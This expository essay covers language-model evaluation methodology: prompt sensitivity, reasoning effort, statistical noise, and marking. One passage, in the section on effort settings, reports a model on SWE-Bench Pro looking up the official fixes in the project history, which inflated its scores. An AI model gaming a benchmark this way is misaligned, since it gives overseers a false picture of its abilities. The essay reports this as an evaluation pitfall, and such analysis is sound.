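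The reply suggests that the models stop early because they misjudge how much room they have. This could explain why their reasoning gets shorter near the collapse. A cap alone could not, because it would make responses pile up at the maximum length. But stopping early would produce incomplete lists of correct moves, whereas Shojaee and colleagues report in a later FAQ that the first wrong move often came long before the limit. An illegal move is a mistake even if the model would also have run out of room later.

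A small, constant error rate would also look like a collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. It would solve 53% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, so accuracy drops steeply even though no single move is harder. With only 25 attempts per size, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to 11%. The steep fall is therefore weak evidence that reasoning suddenly breaks down at a certain size. Lawsen mentions a similar calculation but objects that it ignores a model's ability to adapt, for example by giving a shorter form of the solution.

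The program test measures a different ability from the original test. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model may remember the short program without being able to carry out hundreds of moves one by one. The original finding that supplying an explicit algorithm did not help also suggests this. If the models already knew the method, as Lawsen's test suggests, being told it would add little, and the difficulty would lie in applying it without a mistake. Lawsen also acknowledges running too few trials for strong statistical conclusions, and the reply gives no exact success rates.

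Lawsen's objection is decisive for river crossing with six or more pairs, and the zeros there should not count against any model. It does not explain failures with five or fewer pairs, because those puzzles can be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, published in July 2025, re-tested river crossing and the Tower of Hanoi, and also treats the impossible cases as a serious flaw in the original design. It reports that on the Tower of Hanoi, beyond about eight disks, models broke the rules, repeated positions or produced invalid sequences, which are not errors caused by running out of tokens.

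A cleaner experiment would separate puzzle size from answer length. A tester could give a model a position partway through a 15-disk puzzle, state the algorithm, and ask for only the next 100 moves, which would take about 1,000 tokens. If models made many more mistakes than on 100 moves of a seven-disk puzzle, puzzle size itself would affect accuracy. If they did equally well on both, the earlier failures would look more like errors accumulating over many moves or a tendency to avoid writing long lists.

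## Prompt wording and models trained to reason: the LSAT tests

When Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models an explicit method for the Tower of Hanoi, the scores did not improve. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested more generally whether instructions about reasoning still affect such models. The questions came from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), the multiple-choice exam used by US law schools. Eight reasoning models answered each question under three prompts:

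- The minimal prompt only asked for the answer.
- The structured prompt described the model as an LSAT instructor with a perfect score, set out a five-step method and told it to think step by step.
- The letter-only prompt told the model to respond with the letter of the correct answer and nothing else.

The main set had 1,037 questions from ten past tests, 633 on logical reasoning and 404 on reading comprehension. The last two models in the table are small models from DeepSeek's R1-Distill family. The final two columns show how many equivalence tests each model passed, first according to Ku's main table and then according to the breakdown in the appendix.

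| Model | Minimal | Structured | Letter only | Passed (main table) | Passed (appendix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% | 9 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 8 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 8 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.0% | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
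| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% | 4 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| R1-Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Each model's scores differ by at most 1.5 points between prompts, whereas scores in 2022 differed by up to 33 points across the nine phrases that encouraged reasoning. Ku compared the three prompts with Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two conditions, and found no significant overall difference for any of the eight models.

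### What the equivalence tests add

Ku also ran equivalence tests to check whether the difference between two prompts was smaller than a set margin of two percentage points. Ku ran nine tests per model, comparing each of the three pairs of prompts on all questions, on logical reasoning alone and on reading comprehension alone.

The procedure consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out that the first prompt is better by two points or more, and the other has to rule out that it is worse by two points or more. At the usual 5% level, a model passes both if

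$$|d| + 1.645 \times SE < 2 \text{ points}, \qquad SE \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c}}{n}$$

where d is the measured difference, n is the number of questions, and b + c is the number of questions whose result changed between the two prompts.

GPT-5 gave 12 wrong answers with the minimal prompt and 15 with the letter-only prompt. At most 27 results changed between the prompts, which would happen if it missed no question under both, so the standard error is at most 0.5 points. The left side of the formula is therefore at most 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 points, and GPT-5 was certain to pass.

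The 7-billion-parameter distilled model, by contrast, would have failed even with identical scores across prompts, because too many of its individual results changed. Its Q statistic implies that about 265 results changed between an average pair of prompts. That gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, or 2.6 points when multiplied by 1.645. At that rate of change, passing would take at least 1,700 questions, and a truly stable model would need about 5,500 to have an 80% chance of passing.

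The distilled models' failures therefore leave small effects possible, but they are not evidence that wording affects these models. For the 7B model, the 95% interval for the gain from the structured prompt runs from about −2 to +4 points, which excludes a gain close in size to the 2022 gaps.

### Little room to improve at 98%

The two-point margin is wide for models that are nearly always right. If a new prompt had corrected all 12 of GPT-5's errors, the model's score would have risen by 1.2 points, which would still have counted as negligible. For GPT-5, the equivalence test could therefore only have detected a prompt that lowered the score.

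A small drop in accuracy can also mean a large proportional increase in errors. On the logical-reasoning questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was only 1.6 points lower with the structured prompt than with the minimal one, but its wrong answers rose from 6 to 16.

Some effects can appear only on harder questions. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports GPT-5.4's scores on problems about what is in front of or behind what, each in an original and an equivalent version. At high reasoning effort, the model scored 99.9% on the originals and 99.4% on the equivalents for problems up to size 1,024. At size 2,048, it scored 94.0% on the originals and 65.0% on the equivalents. The researchers also presented the largest problems differently, so size may not be the only cause of the wider gap. A tester who stopped at 1,024 would have concluded that the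 version hardly mattered. This experiment changed the question, whereas Ku changed only the instructions around it, and a model could be sensitive to one change and not the other.

QwQ-32B and the distilled models are more informative than GPT-5 here because a better prompt could have raised their scores noticeably. QwQ-32B missed about 70 questions under every prompt, and its three scores were within 0.1 points of each other.

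Memorization could also explain the stable scores. All 1,037 questions are older than the models' training cutoffs, and a model that has memorized an answer can produce it even with a poor prompt. Ku's second set, the 77 questions of the April 2025 test, is newer than every cutoff. On these, the large models scored within 3 points of their results on the older questions, which suggests that memorization played little part, though 77 questions are too few to rule out a modest effect.

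In Ku's data, changing GPT-5's prompt moved its score by at most 0.3 points, less than an unexplained 1.5-point difference between two runs. In a separate experiment, GPT-5 answered each of the 1,037 questions five times, and its first answers scored 97.3%, with 16 fewer correct than in the minimal-prompt run. McNemar's statistic for this difference is at least 5.6, regardless of how the errors in the two runs overlap. Different sampling settings or a change in the hosted service could be responsible.

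### A false alarm on 77 questions

On the April 2025 test, wording seemed to matter for one model, R1-Distill Llama 8B, which scored 53.2% with the minimal prompt, 59.7% with the structured one and 70.1% with the letter-only one (p = .010). Long explanations may confuse a small model, and telling it to give only one letter may prevent that, but this is speculation.

This pattern did not appear on the 1,037 older questions. The same model scored 63.2%, 61.7% and 62.7% (p = .617), and this time the letter-only prompt scored half a point lower than the minimal one. The 95% interval for that difference is about three points either way, which rules out a true gain of 17 points on those questions.

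Ku ran this test on eight models, so a p-value of .010 is weaker evidence than it would be from a single test. If wording affected none of the models and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value this low would be 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%, and the chance of at least one below the usual .05 threshold would be 34%. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives .00625 here, so the result is not significant after correction.

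Much of the apparent gain probably came from the minimal prompt's low starting score of 53.2%. When Ku shuffled the answer options on the same 77 questions, which should not matter, the model's score rose to 64.9%. On the larger set, shuffling changed the score by only 0.1 points. Chance lowered the minimal prompt's original score and raised the letter-only prompt's score to 70.1%.

Ku's exception for Gemini 2.5 Pro deserves the same suspicion. The model's logical reasoning score dropped with the structured prompt (p = .009), but this is one of 16 such tests by section on the larger set, and nobody has repeated it on new questions. Kimi K2 Thinking also did worst on logical reasoning with the structured prompt (p = .046), while DeepSeek-R1 did slightly better with it. The structured prompt is the one most worth checking in any repeat of the experiment.

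### Why asking for one letter did not stop the reasoning

An ordinary model that follows an instruction to give only a letter has to choose its answer immediately. A reasoning model first writes its chain of thought in a separate part of the response, and the instruction applies to what comes afterwards, so the prompt's wording no longer determines whether the model reasons.

The distilled models are the best evidence for this in Ku's results. Both scored well above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, and the letter-only prompt lowered neither score by more than half a point. If it had suppressed their reasoning, their scores would probably have dropped much further.

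Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *RCCM*, gave 60 mathematics problems to Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, and Phi-4 Mini Reasoning, a model trained to reason, and asked for at most three short lines of reasoning. Qwen typically wrote about 4 tokens and Phi about 940. Compared with a request for full reasoning, Qwen's accuracy fell by more than 50 points on average over three repetitions.

With output capped at 2,048 tokens, the instruction to reason in three lines raised Phi's score from 37 to 45 of the 60 problems. In seven of the eight newly correct cases, the response had previously hit the cap and now finished. When one of the two researchers checked whether each response committed to the right answer, the gain shrank to four problems, from 44 to 48, which could be chance. The instruction shortened the reasoning somewhat, but not nearly to three lines.

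Reasoning models generally seem to be poor at following instructions about their reasoning. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested this directly and found no significant change in compliance for the three models given a second wording.

### With reasoning switched off

Ku also switched reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, the only two of the eight that allowed this. On the 77-question test, Claude Opus 4 fell from 98.7% to 90.9%. This is the drop of up to 8 points in Ku's abstract, and it amounts to six questions. The larger set gives a better estimate:

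| Model | Reasoning on | Reasoning off | Right only with reasoning | Right only without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 95.5% | 38 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 33 | 7 |

Both losses are statistically significant (p < .001), and GPT-5's errors rose from 12 to 47. Claude's loss came almost entirely from the logical reasoning questions. It answered 28 of them correctly only when it reasoned first and 3 correctly only when it didn't. On reading comprehension, the counts were 5 and 4.

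These figures may understate what reasoning contributes. The runs with reasoning on have the same scores as the minimal-prompt runs. That prompt doesn't forbid an explanation, so a model with its reasoning switched off could still have worked through the question in its visible answer.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that models often write out reasoning even when the prompt forbids it. They asked 29 open-weight models, with any reasoning mode turned off, to give the final answer without working. On GSM8K and MATH-500, 43% of the answers were longer than 16 tokens, and well over half of those contained a step of reasoning.

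The gain from "Let's think step by step" depends greatly on which kind of direct answer it is compared with. The researchers forced direct answers by beginning the reply themselves and stopping the model after 16 more tokens. On MATH-500, the phrase raised the accuracy of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off, by 2.7 points over the direct answers it gave on request and by 16.0 points over the forced ones.

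Qwen4-Max gave long answers to 79% of the questions even when asked for the answer alone, which could explain most of that difference. If those answers were about as accurate as answers with a chain of thought, and the other 21% about as accurate as forced answers, the phrase could help only on the 21%. The expected gain would then be 16.0 × 0.21, or 3.4 points.

Wording matters in this setting because it changes how often a model writes out its working. On GSM8K, almost every answer was long when the prompt didn't mention working, and a third were long when it forbade working under any circumstances. Wherever the wording appreciably changed a model's share of long answers, its accuracy rose with that share. The accuracy of forced answers stayed between 22.8% and 25.1% across six wordings.

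This also complicates comparisons with results from 2022. Kojima and colleagues started the model's answer with "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which was closer to forcing a direct answer than to asking for one. Trigger phrases appear to help less now than they did then, and part of that decline may come from baselines that already contain reasoning. Forcing an answer also has a drawback, because some models behave oddly when someone else writes the start of their reply.

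The wording of a reasoning prompt can still matter when built-in reasoning is off. For Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, eight models answered questions in English and Chinese about what a speaker really means, such as whether "I'm more of a night owl" means no. The researchers disabled or minimized the models' own reasoning and tried three wordings of each prompt:

| Prompt type | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 |
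|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 65.2% | 65.0% | 65.3% |
| Reason step by step | 65.8% | 66.4% | 64.8% |
| Consider the speaker's thoughts and intentions | 66.8% | 66.8% | 68.5% |

Scores did not differ significantly among the three direct prompts (p = .77), but they did among the step-by-step prompts (p < .001). The spread of 1.5 points is small but larger than the average benefit of reasoning step by step, about half a point. The models did slightly worse with the third wording, the only one that prescribed a procedure, than with no reasoning prompt.

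The comparison is somewhat uneven. The direct prompts differed in trivial ways, such as the wording "short stories" or "texts" for the material, whereas one step-by-step prompt included an instruction to go through every option in turn. A bigger change in meaning would probably have a bigger effect.

### What developers and users recommend

Advice on trigger phrases for reasoning models is inconsistent. OpenAI recommends stating the goal without prescribing every step, but according to *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), the recommended mathematics prompt for DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ includes "Please reason step by step" and an instruction to put the final answer in a box. The box makes the answer easy for a program to find, so the prompt may be worth using even if "Please reason step by step" has no effect.

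*The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, recommends telling a model to "think hard". Some models now set their own reasoning length, and the guide reports that they often get a question wrong when they reason only briefly. A phrase could then have some effect again by making them reason longer. The guide's evidence is a handful of conversations, and it also cites work in which chain-of-thought prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' scores on cognitive psychology tasks.

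A trigger phrase can also come after the model's first answer. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, trained small Qwen and Llama models to reason, then asked them to reconsider and think the problem through step by step. On MATH-500, this raised accuracy by 8.4 points where the models had been most uncertain. The second attempt itself may have helped as much as the wording.

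### How far effort settings move scores

Reasoning-effort settings can change scores far more than wording did in Ku's tests. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests models on data work of the kind done in large companies, *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tests whether they pick the right meaning of a word, and *CaveBench* (2026) tests physical reasoning from images. The table compares low effort with the highest level tested:

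| Model | Test | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | *Argo-Bench* | 33.3 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Largest front/behind problems, original version | 64.5% | 94.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | Word meanings | 77.0% | 84.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Word meanings | 95.0% | 95.6% |
| Sol (OpenAI) | *CaveBench* | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini | *CaveBench* | 15.5% | 8.0% |

The two results on word meanings show the ceiling effect again. GPT-5 Nano gained more than seven points, while GPT-5.5, which could have gained at most five, gained 0.6.

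Gemini's score on *CaveBench* fell from 31 correct answers out of 200 to 16. McNemar's statistic for these totals is at least 4.2, just above the threshold for significance, but the questions are not independent because they come in groups of ten about the same scene. The researchers suggest that with more effort a model may look at more details of an image and misread some of them.

On long tasks, a few runs per setting are not enough to rank the higher effort levels. In *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 analyzed particle-physics data three times at each effort level. Low effort was clearly worse, reaching at most 11% of an expert's score. Medium, high and maximum effort averaged 36%, 49% and 38%, but the three runs at the default setting alone ranged from 8% to 89%.

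Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, examined how results on individual tasks change when effort rises. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 computing tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra-high. It lost eight tasks and gained five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a science test, raising the effort of an open-weight model called Inkling from low to medium gained 21 questions and lost 5, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. Still, Inkling failed all four attempts at medium effort on some questions it had solved at low.

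More effort can also change how a model completes a task. In SWE-Bench Pro, models fix bugs in real software. The original test files included the project's history, where a model could find the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A tester who saw only the original scores could have attributed some successes to better reasoning when the model had looked up the fix.

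## What a robustness check can establish about ability

A high score may come from looking up the answer, as GPT-5.6-sol did on some software tasks, and a low one may come from the output cap or the marking program. Repeating a test under other settings can expose such causes, but how much the repetition proves depends on the conclusion at stake. These are the main cases so far:

| Experiment | What changed | Questions | Conclusion at stake | Outcome |
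|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kojima and colleagues | 16 trigger phrases | 600 | Encouraging reasoning raises accuracy | Held, but the order of the top phrases is uncertain |
| Kojima and colleagues | 2 answer-extraction phrases | 2,290 | The trigger phrase helps on StrategyQA | A 42-point gain disappeared |
| Eisape and colleagues | 4 prompts, temperatures 0.25–0.75, caps of 50–100 tokens | 27 syllogism types | The results do not depend on the chosen settings | Held for one small model |
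| Renze and Guven | Temperatures 0–1 | 1,000 | Temperature does not affect problem solving | Held for average accuracy |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Seeds, temperatures 0–1, caps of 4,096–131,072 tokens | 30 (AIME 2024) | New training methods improve small models | Several published gains shrank |
| Ku | 3 prompts | 1,037 | Wording hardly matters to reasoning models | Held within two points for the strongest models |
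| Lawsen | A program instead of a list of moves | One 15-disk puzzle | Models cannot solve large Tower of Hanoi puzzles | Weakened above 12 disks, but not at eight |

A robustness check does not always need many settings. Two extraction phrases were enough to undermine the StrategyQA result, because one fair setting without the gain refutes the claim that the trigger phrase helps regardless of how the model gives its answer. Agreement between settings is weaker evidence, because it covers only the settings tested.

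### Stable scores, stable rankings and abilities

A model that is guessing can have the most consistent score across prompts. *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models understand indirect answers. When Esther invites Juan to a party and he replies "I have to work", the model should assign a higher probability to "which means no" than to "which means yes". The test had 600 such exchanges and six prompt templates. BlenderBot, a model trained on conversations, varied least across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, but its average was 53.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 averaged 81.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

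A model's average accuracy can also stay nearly the same across runs while its answers to individual questions change. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) ran nine open-weight models with five seeds at temperature 0.7. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy varied by only 2.3 points between seeds, but two runs gave the same answer to a question only 54.4% of the time.

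A change can move every score without changing the ranking, as the lower output cap did in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*. The four models there were at least 4 points apart, and the cap affected them similarly.

When models are close, small changes in score can reorder them. If one scores 80% and another 79%, they can trade places although neither moves by more than a point. For a ranking, it matters whether a setting affects the models differently. When Nalbandyan and colleagues reordered the answer options on MMLU-Pro, the lead of Llama-3.1 405B over the 70B version ranged from about 1 point to about 12.

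### How much comes from questions, draws and wording

Wang separates the noise in a score into two parts. Let A be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let x be the question:

$$\operatorname{Var}(A) = \operatorname{Var}_x\big(E[A \mid x]\big) + E_x\big(\operatorname{Var}[A \mid x]\big)$$

The first term is there because some questions are harder than others, so a different set would give a different score. The second is there because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Dividing both terms by the number of questions gives the variance each contributes to the overall score.

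In the 2025 re-test, R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. For a single run, the total standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.287 \times 0.713}{30}} \approx 8.26 \text{ points}$$

This figure already includes the noise between seeds. Subtracting that part leaves √(8.26² − 4.8²), or about 6.7 points, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging more runs has this effect:

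| Runs averaged | Noise from random draws | Noise from questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 30 | 0.9 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

More seeds can't reduce the 6.7 points because every run uses the same 30 questions. If the 2024 papers contain unusually many problems that suit the model, every run includes those problems. Four times as many questions would halve both kinds of noise. The split is approximate because ten seeds give a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The same model had a standard deviation of 6.3 points with 20 seeds and other sampling settings, which would leave 5.3 points for the questions instead of 6.7.

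Extra runs are much more useful in a paired comparison of two models, where much of the noise from the questions cancels out. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. If the two scores are treated as independent, they have to differ by at least 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing the questions or averaging many runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also criticizes error bars based only on repeated runs, as on Terminal-Bench, because they leave out the noise from the questions.

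Wording adds a third source of variation. Ruis and colleagues ran each of their six templates 11 times with text-davinci-002. Repeats of the same template typically differed by 0.1 to 0.4 points, whereas the template averages ranged from 67.4% to 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard error from having only 600 questions was 1.9 points. Wording therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of questions, and far more than repetition. Some of the 2.4 points is noise, since by Wang's rule of thumb for paired differences, six equally good templates would still have spread by about 1.3 points. The repeats differed unusually little because the researchers compared the probabilities of two fixed continuations instead of sampling text.

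Adding questions does not remove the error from wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows that error bars that ignore this error become less trustworthy as the data grow. Suppose a model's accuracy averages 80% over all reasonable phrases, with a standard deviation of 2 points between phrases, and a tester picks one phrase at random. With 500 questions, an ordinary 95% interval would contain the 80% average about 81% of the time. With 50,000 questions, the interval would be ten times narrower but would still be based on one phrase, so it would contain the average only about 14% of the time.

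Estimates of how much wording affects scores can include random variation from sampling. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested changes that should not affect the answer, such as typos, extra characters and paraphrases. It split the variance in scores into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. The second part reached half of the total for some models. But *Brittlebench* ran each version only once, so this part also includes random variation from sampling, and the paper calls its estimate an upper bound for models that sample their answers. With R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME 2024, sampling alone accounts for about a third of the variance, which this method would attribute to wording even if wording had no effect.

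Even a large effect inside a model may leave its answers unchanged. In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) found that the prompt template typically moved the token scores more than the question did in models of up to 4 billion parameters. But softmax turns those scores into probabilities using only the differences between them, so if a template adds 5 to every token's score, the probabilities stay the same.

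### Settings that depend on each other

Testing one setting at a time can miss the best combination. In this invented example, the tester starts with the short phrase and the low cap:

| Phrase | Cap of 128 tokens | Cap of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| "Answer briefly." | 60% | 62% |
| "Explain every step." | 45% | 85% |

Raising the cap alone gains 2 points, and switching to the detailed phrase alone loses 15, so the tester would conclude that the cap hardly matters and that the short phrase is better. Both conclusions are wrong for the one untested combination, the detailed phrase with the high cap. Raising the cap gains 40 points with the detailed phrase, enough for it to outscore the short one.

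Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models*, found a real interaction of this kind. Diffusion language models fill in a fixed number of blank positions over many rounds, so the tester sets the length of the response in advance. On GSM8K, going from 64 to 128 positions raised accuracy with all five prompts. Beyond 128, accuracy kept rising with the four prompts that asked for reasoning and leveled off after 512. It fell with the fifth prompt, which didn't ask for reasoning, because the model tended to skip the intermediate steps and give only the answer.

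A tester who used only that last prompt would have concluded that long outputs lower scores. The fall probably wouldn't occur in an ordinary model, which can stop when it has finished. The rise is more likely to occur there too, since detailed reasoning needs a long enough output in either type of model.

Eisape and colleagues tested eight combinations by changing one setting at a time. With the same number of runs, they could have tested every combination of two prompts, the lowest and highest temperatures, and the lowest and highest output caps. This would have shown whether the effect of one setting depended on another, but it would have left out the intermediate values and two of the prompts.

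### How much of the variation comes from marking?

Researchers began to treat testing with a single prompt as a serious problem in 2023 and 2024. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the prompt's formatting could move accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tests. Mizrahi and colleagues showed that paraphrasing the instructions changes how models rank, and recommended testing with many prompts by default. Polo and colleagues then looked for a more efficient way to estimate the distribution of accuracy across prompts.

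Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argued that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid marking. They tested seven models with 12 prompts per test. The conventional method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities a model gives to the options, without letting it write anything. In the alternative, the model writes an answer and a second model judges whether it matches the answer key.

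For each pair of prompts, the researchers calculated how similarly the two ranked the models. A value of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages for the same four open-weight models under both methods:

| Test | Option probabilities | Written answer and judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
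| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts with the conventional method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge. On the MATH benchmark, where the marking program already recognized equivalent expressions, the rankings were equally stable with both methods, at 0.96.

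The MATH result supports the explanation, and so does the StrategyQA gain that vanished in 2022 when the extraction phrase changed. The multiple-choice results are less conclusive because the switch to a judge also let the model write before committing to an answer, and any reasoning it wrote might have made the prompt's wording less important. To isolate the effect of marking, a tester would have to mark the same written responses with both the judge and a rigid program.

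Some sensitivity to the prompt remains even with human markers. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 prompts. All 12 answers received the same mark on 73% of the questions, and at least one prompt changed the result on the rest. The average score can still be steady, because even if each answer independently had only a 2.6% chance of departing from the usual result, all 12 would agree only about 73% of the time.

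Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) replied in *JudgeSense* that judge models are themselves sensitive to wording. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also gave every judge each instruction twice to measure how often its answer changed when the wording did not. Rewording reduced agreement beyond that baseline on all four kinds of task, most of all when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5. By the researchers' own threshold, the effect was large enough to matter in practice on two of the four.

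In a much smaller experiment, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two responses. The majority verdict stayed the same on 8 of 10 questions for one judge and 7 of 10 for the other.

These judges had harder tasks than the judge in Hua and colleagues' experiment, which only had to compare an answer with the key. When they replaced Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as judge on ARC-Challenge, no model's average accuracy changed by more than 0.8 points. But Hua and colleagues did not reword the judge's instructions, so the objection may still apply to their method.

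*When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids using judges by asking models for answers of an exact length and counting the words with a program. Nine models complied with "Answer using exactly N words" 54.9% of the time. Compliance fell to 36.7% when a similar sentence put the number at the end, and to 33.8% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N." In a related test of 11 models, one awkward wording reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs.

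This refutes the idea that wording matters only because markers misread correct answers. It doesn't show that rewording a mathematics prompt changes how well a model reasons, since counting words while writing is a different skill. *Brittlebench* is closer to ordinary tests, and it found that clean paraphrases had little effect. Even the worst paraphrase lowered the scores of Claude Opus 4.5 and the three Qwen models by only 0.4 to 1.2 points on average, though GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 5.7. Typos and similar damage to words lowered the scores of all eight models by between 6 and 10 points.

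Rigid marking therefore seems to explain some of the most extreme swings, such as Gemma 2's, but wording still has a smaller effect that varies with the task.

### Reporting the best, the average or the worst phrase

A tester who uses several phrases has to decide which result to report. The best score is the right one to report when the question is whether a model can do something at all. The average estimates what someone would get without tuning the prompt, if the tested phrases resemble what people write. The worst score matters to a company that can't control its users' wording but needs the model to work anyway.

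The choice can change a comparison. On AGIEval, a collection of human exam questions, Nalbandyan and colleagues combined the results for different prompts, seeds and orders of the answer options:

| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 68.8% | 72.4% |
| Yi-1.5 34B | 60.6% | 71.1% |

The models' best scores are almost equal, but their worst scores differ by 8 points. Someone who can test prompts in advance might reasonably choose the smaller model, while someone who can't has good reason to prefer the larger one.

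The highest score is biased upward, as in the searches for trigger phrases, and the lowest is biased downward. The losses in *Brittlebench* are also biased, because each is the largest drop within a group of changes. Scoring the chosen phrases on new questions would correct for this bias.

An average depends on which prompts go into it. Nalbandyan and colleagues left one of their ten prompts, which told the model to reply with only a single letter, out of the multiple-choice analysis because it sharply lowered every model's accuracy. They call the drop curious, but the instruction probably stopped these ordinary models from reasoning before they answered. Leaving the prompt out is sensible for an average over prompts that allow reasoning, but in a worst-case result it removes the case a user would want to know about.

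### From a score to an ability

A pass is stronger evidence of an ability than a failure is of its absence. Suppose a model with the ability shows it in half of all fair settings, and a model without it passes the same test only 1% of the time. A pass is then 50 times as likely from a model with the ability, while a failure is only about twice as likely from a model without it (99% versus 50%). Three independent failures are about eight times as likely from a model without the ability. But if all three tests had the same tight output cap, the three failures might be little stronger evidence than one.

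How strongly a pass indicates ability depends on the 1% chance that a model without the ability would pass. If such a model could pass 30% of the time by remembering the answers, a model with the ability would be only about twice as likely to pass. Guessing and selecting the best result also make a pass weaker evidence, so a tester has to rule out all three before treating a high score as evidence of ability.

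The order of the answer options alone can spoil a test. Manik and Wang found that the correct answer was option A in all 500 of their questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. A program that always chose A would have scored 100%. After they shuffled the options, the same program would have scored 23.8%, while the best model reached 69.8%.

At the other extreme, Wang points out that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. The model could not have memorized a solution, and its chance of guessing a proof is close to zero. A hundred failures on open problems would reveal almost nothing, because everyone expects failure.

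People who reject the claim that failure is weak evidence often argue that a competent reasoner should not need a special phrase. Ruis and colleagues make a version of this argument about indirect answers. People learn to understand these as part of learning a language, so the researchers think a model should manage with any prompt in coherent natural language. Their human participants averaged 86.2%. Without this argument, people could excuse any failure by pointing out that there is always another phrase nobody has tried. When the researchers tried three more prompts on three models, the average results did not improve.

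Their other results count against the argument. Cohere-command, an instruction-trained model, scored 60.2% without examples and 72.8% with one solved example in the prompt. Examples with random labels worked just as well, so they can't have taught the model what indirect answers mean. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly clarified the format of the task.

They also showed text-davinci-002 both versions of a sentence and asked which was coherent. Its accuracy fell from 71.3% to between 48.9% and 59.3%, depending on how it had to name its choice. That question was also in coherent natural language, but a tester who used only this format would have found almost no sign of the ability.

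Linguists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, what a speaker knows of a language, from performance, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone may know the grammar of a very long sentence but still lose track of it because their memory is limited. Similarly, the answer format and the room for written steps can interfere with a language model's performance.

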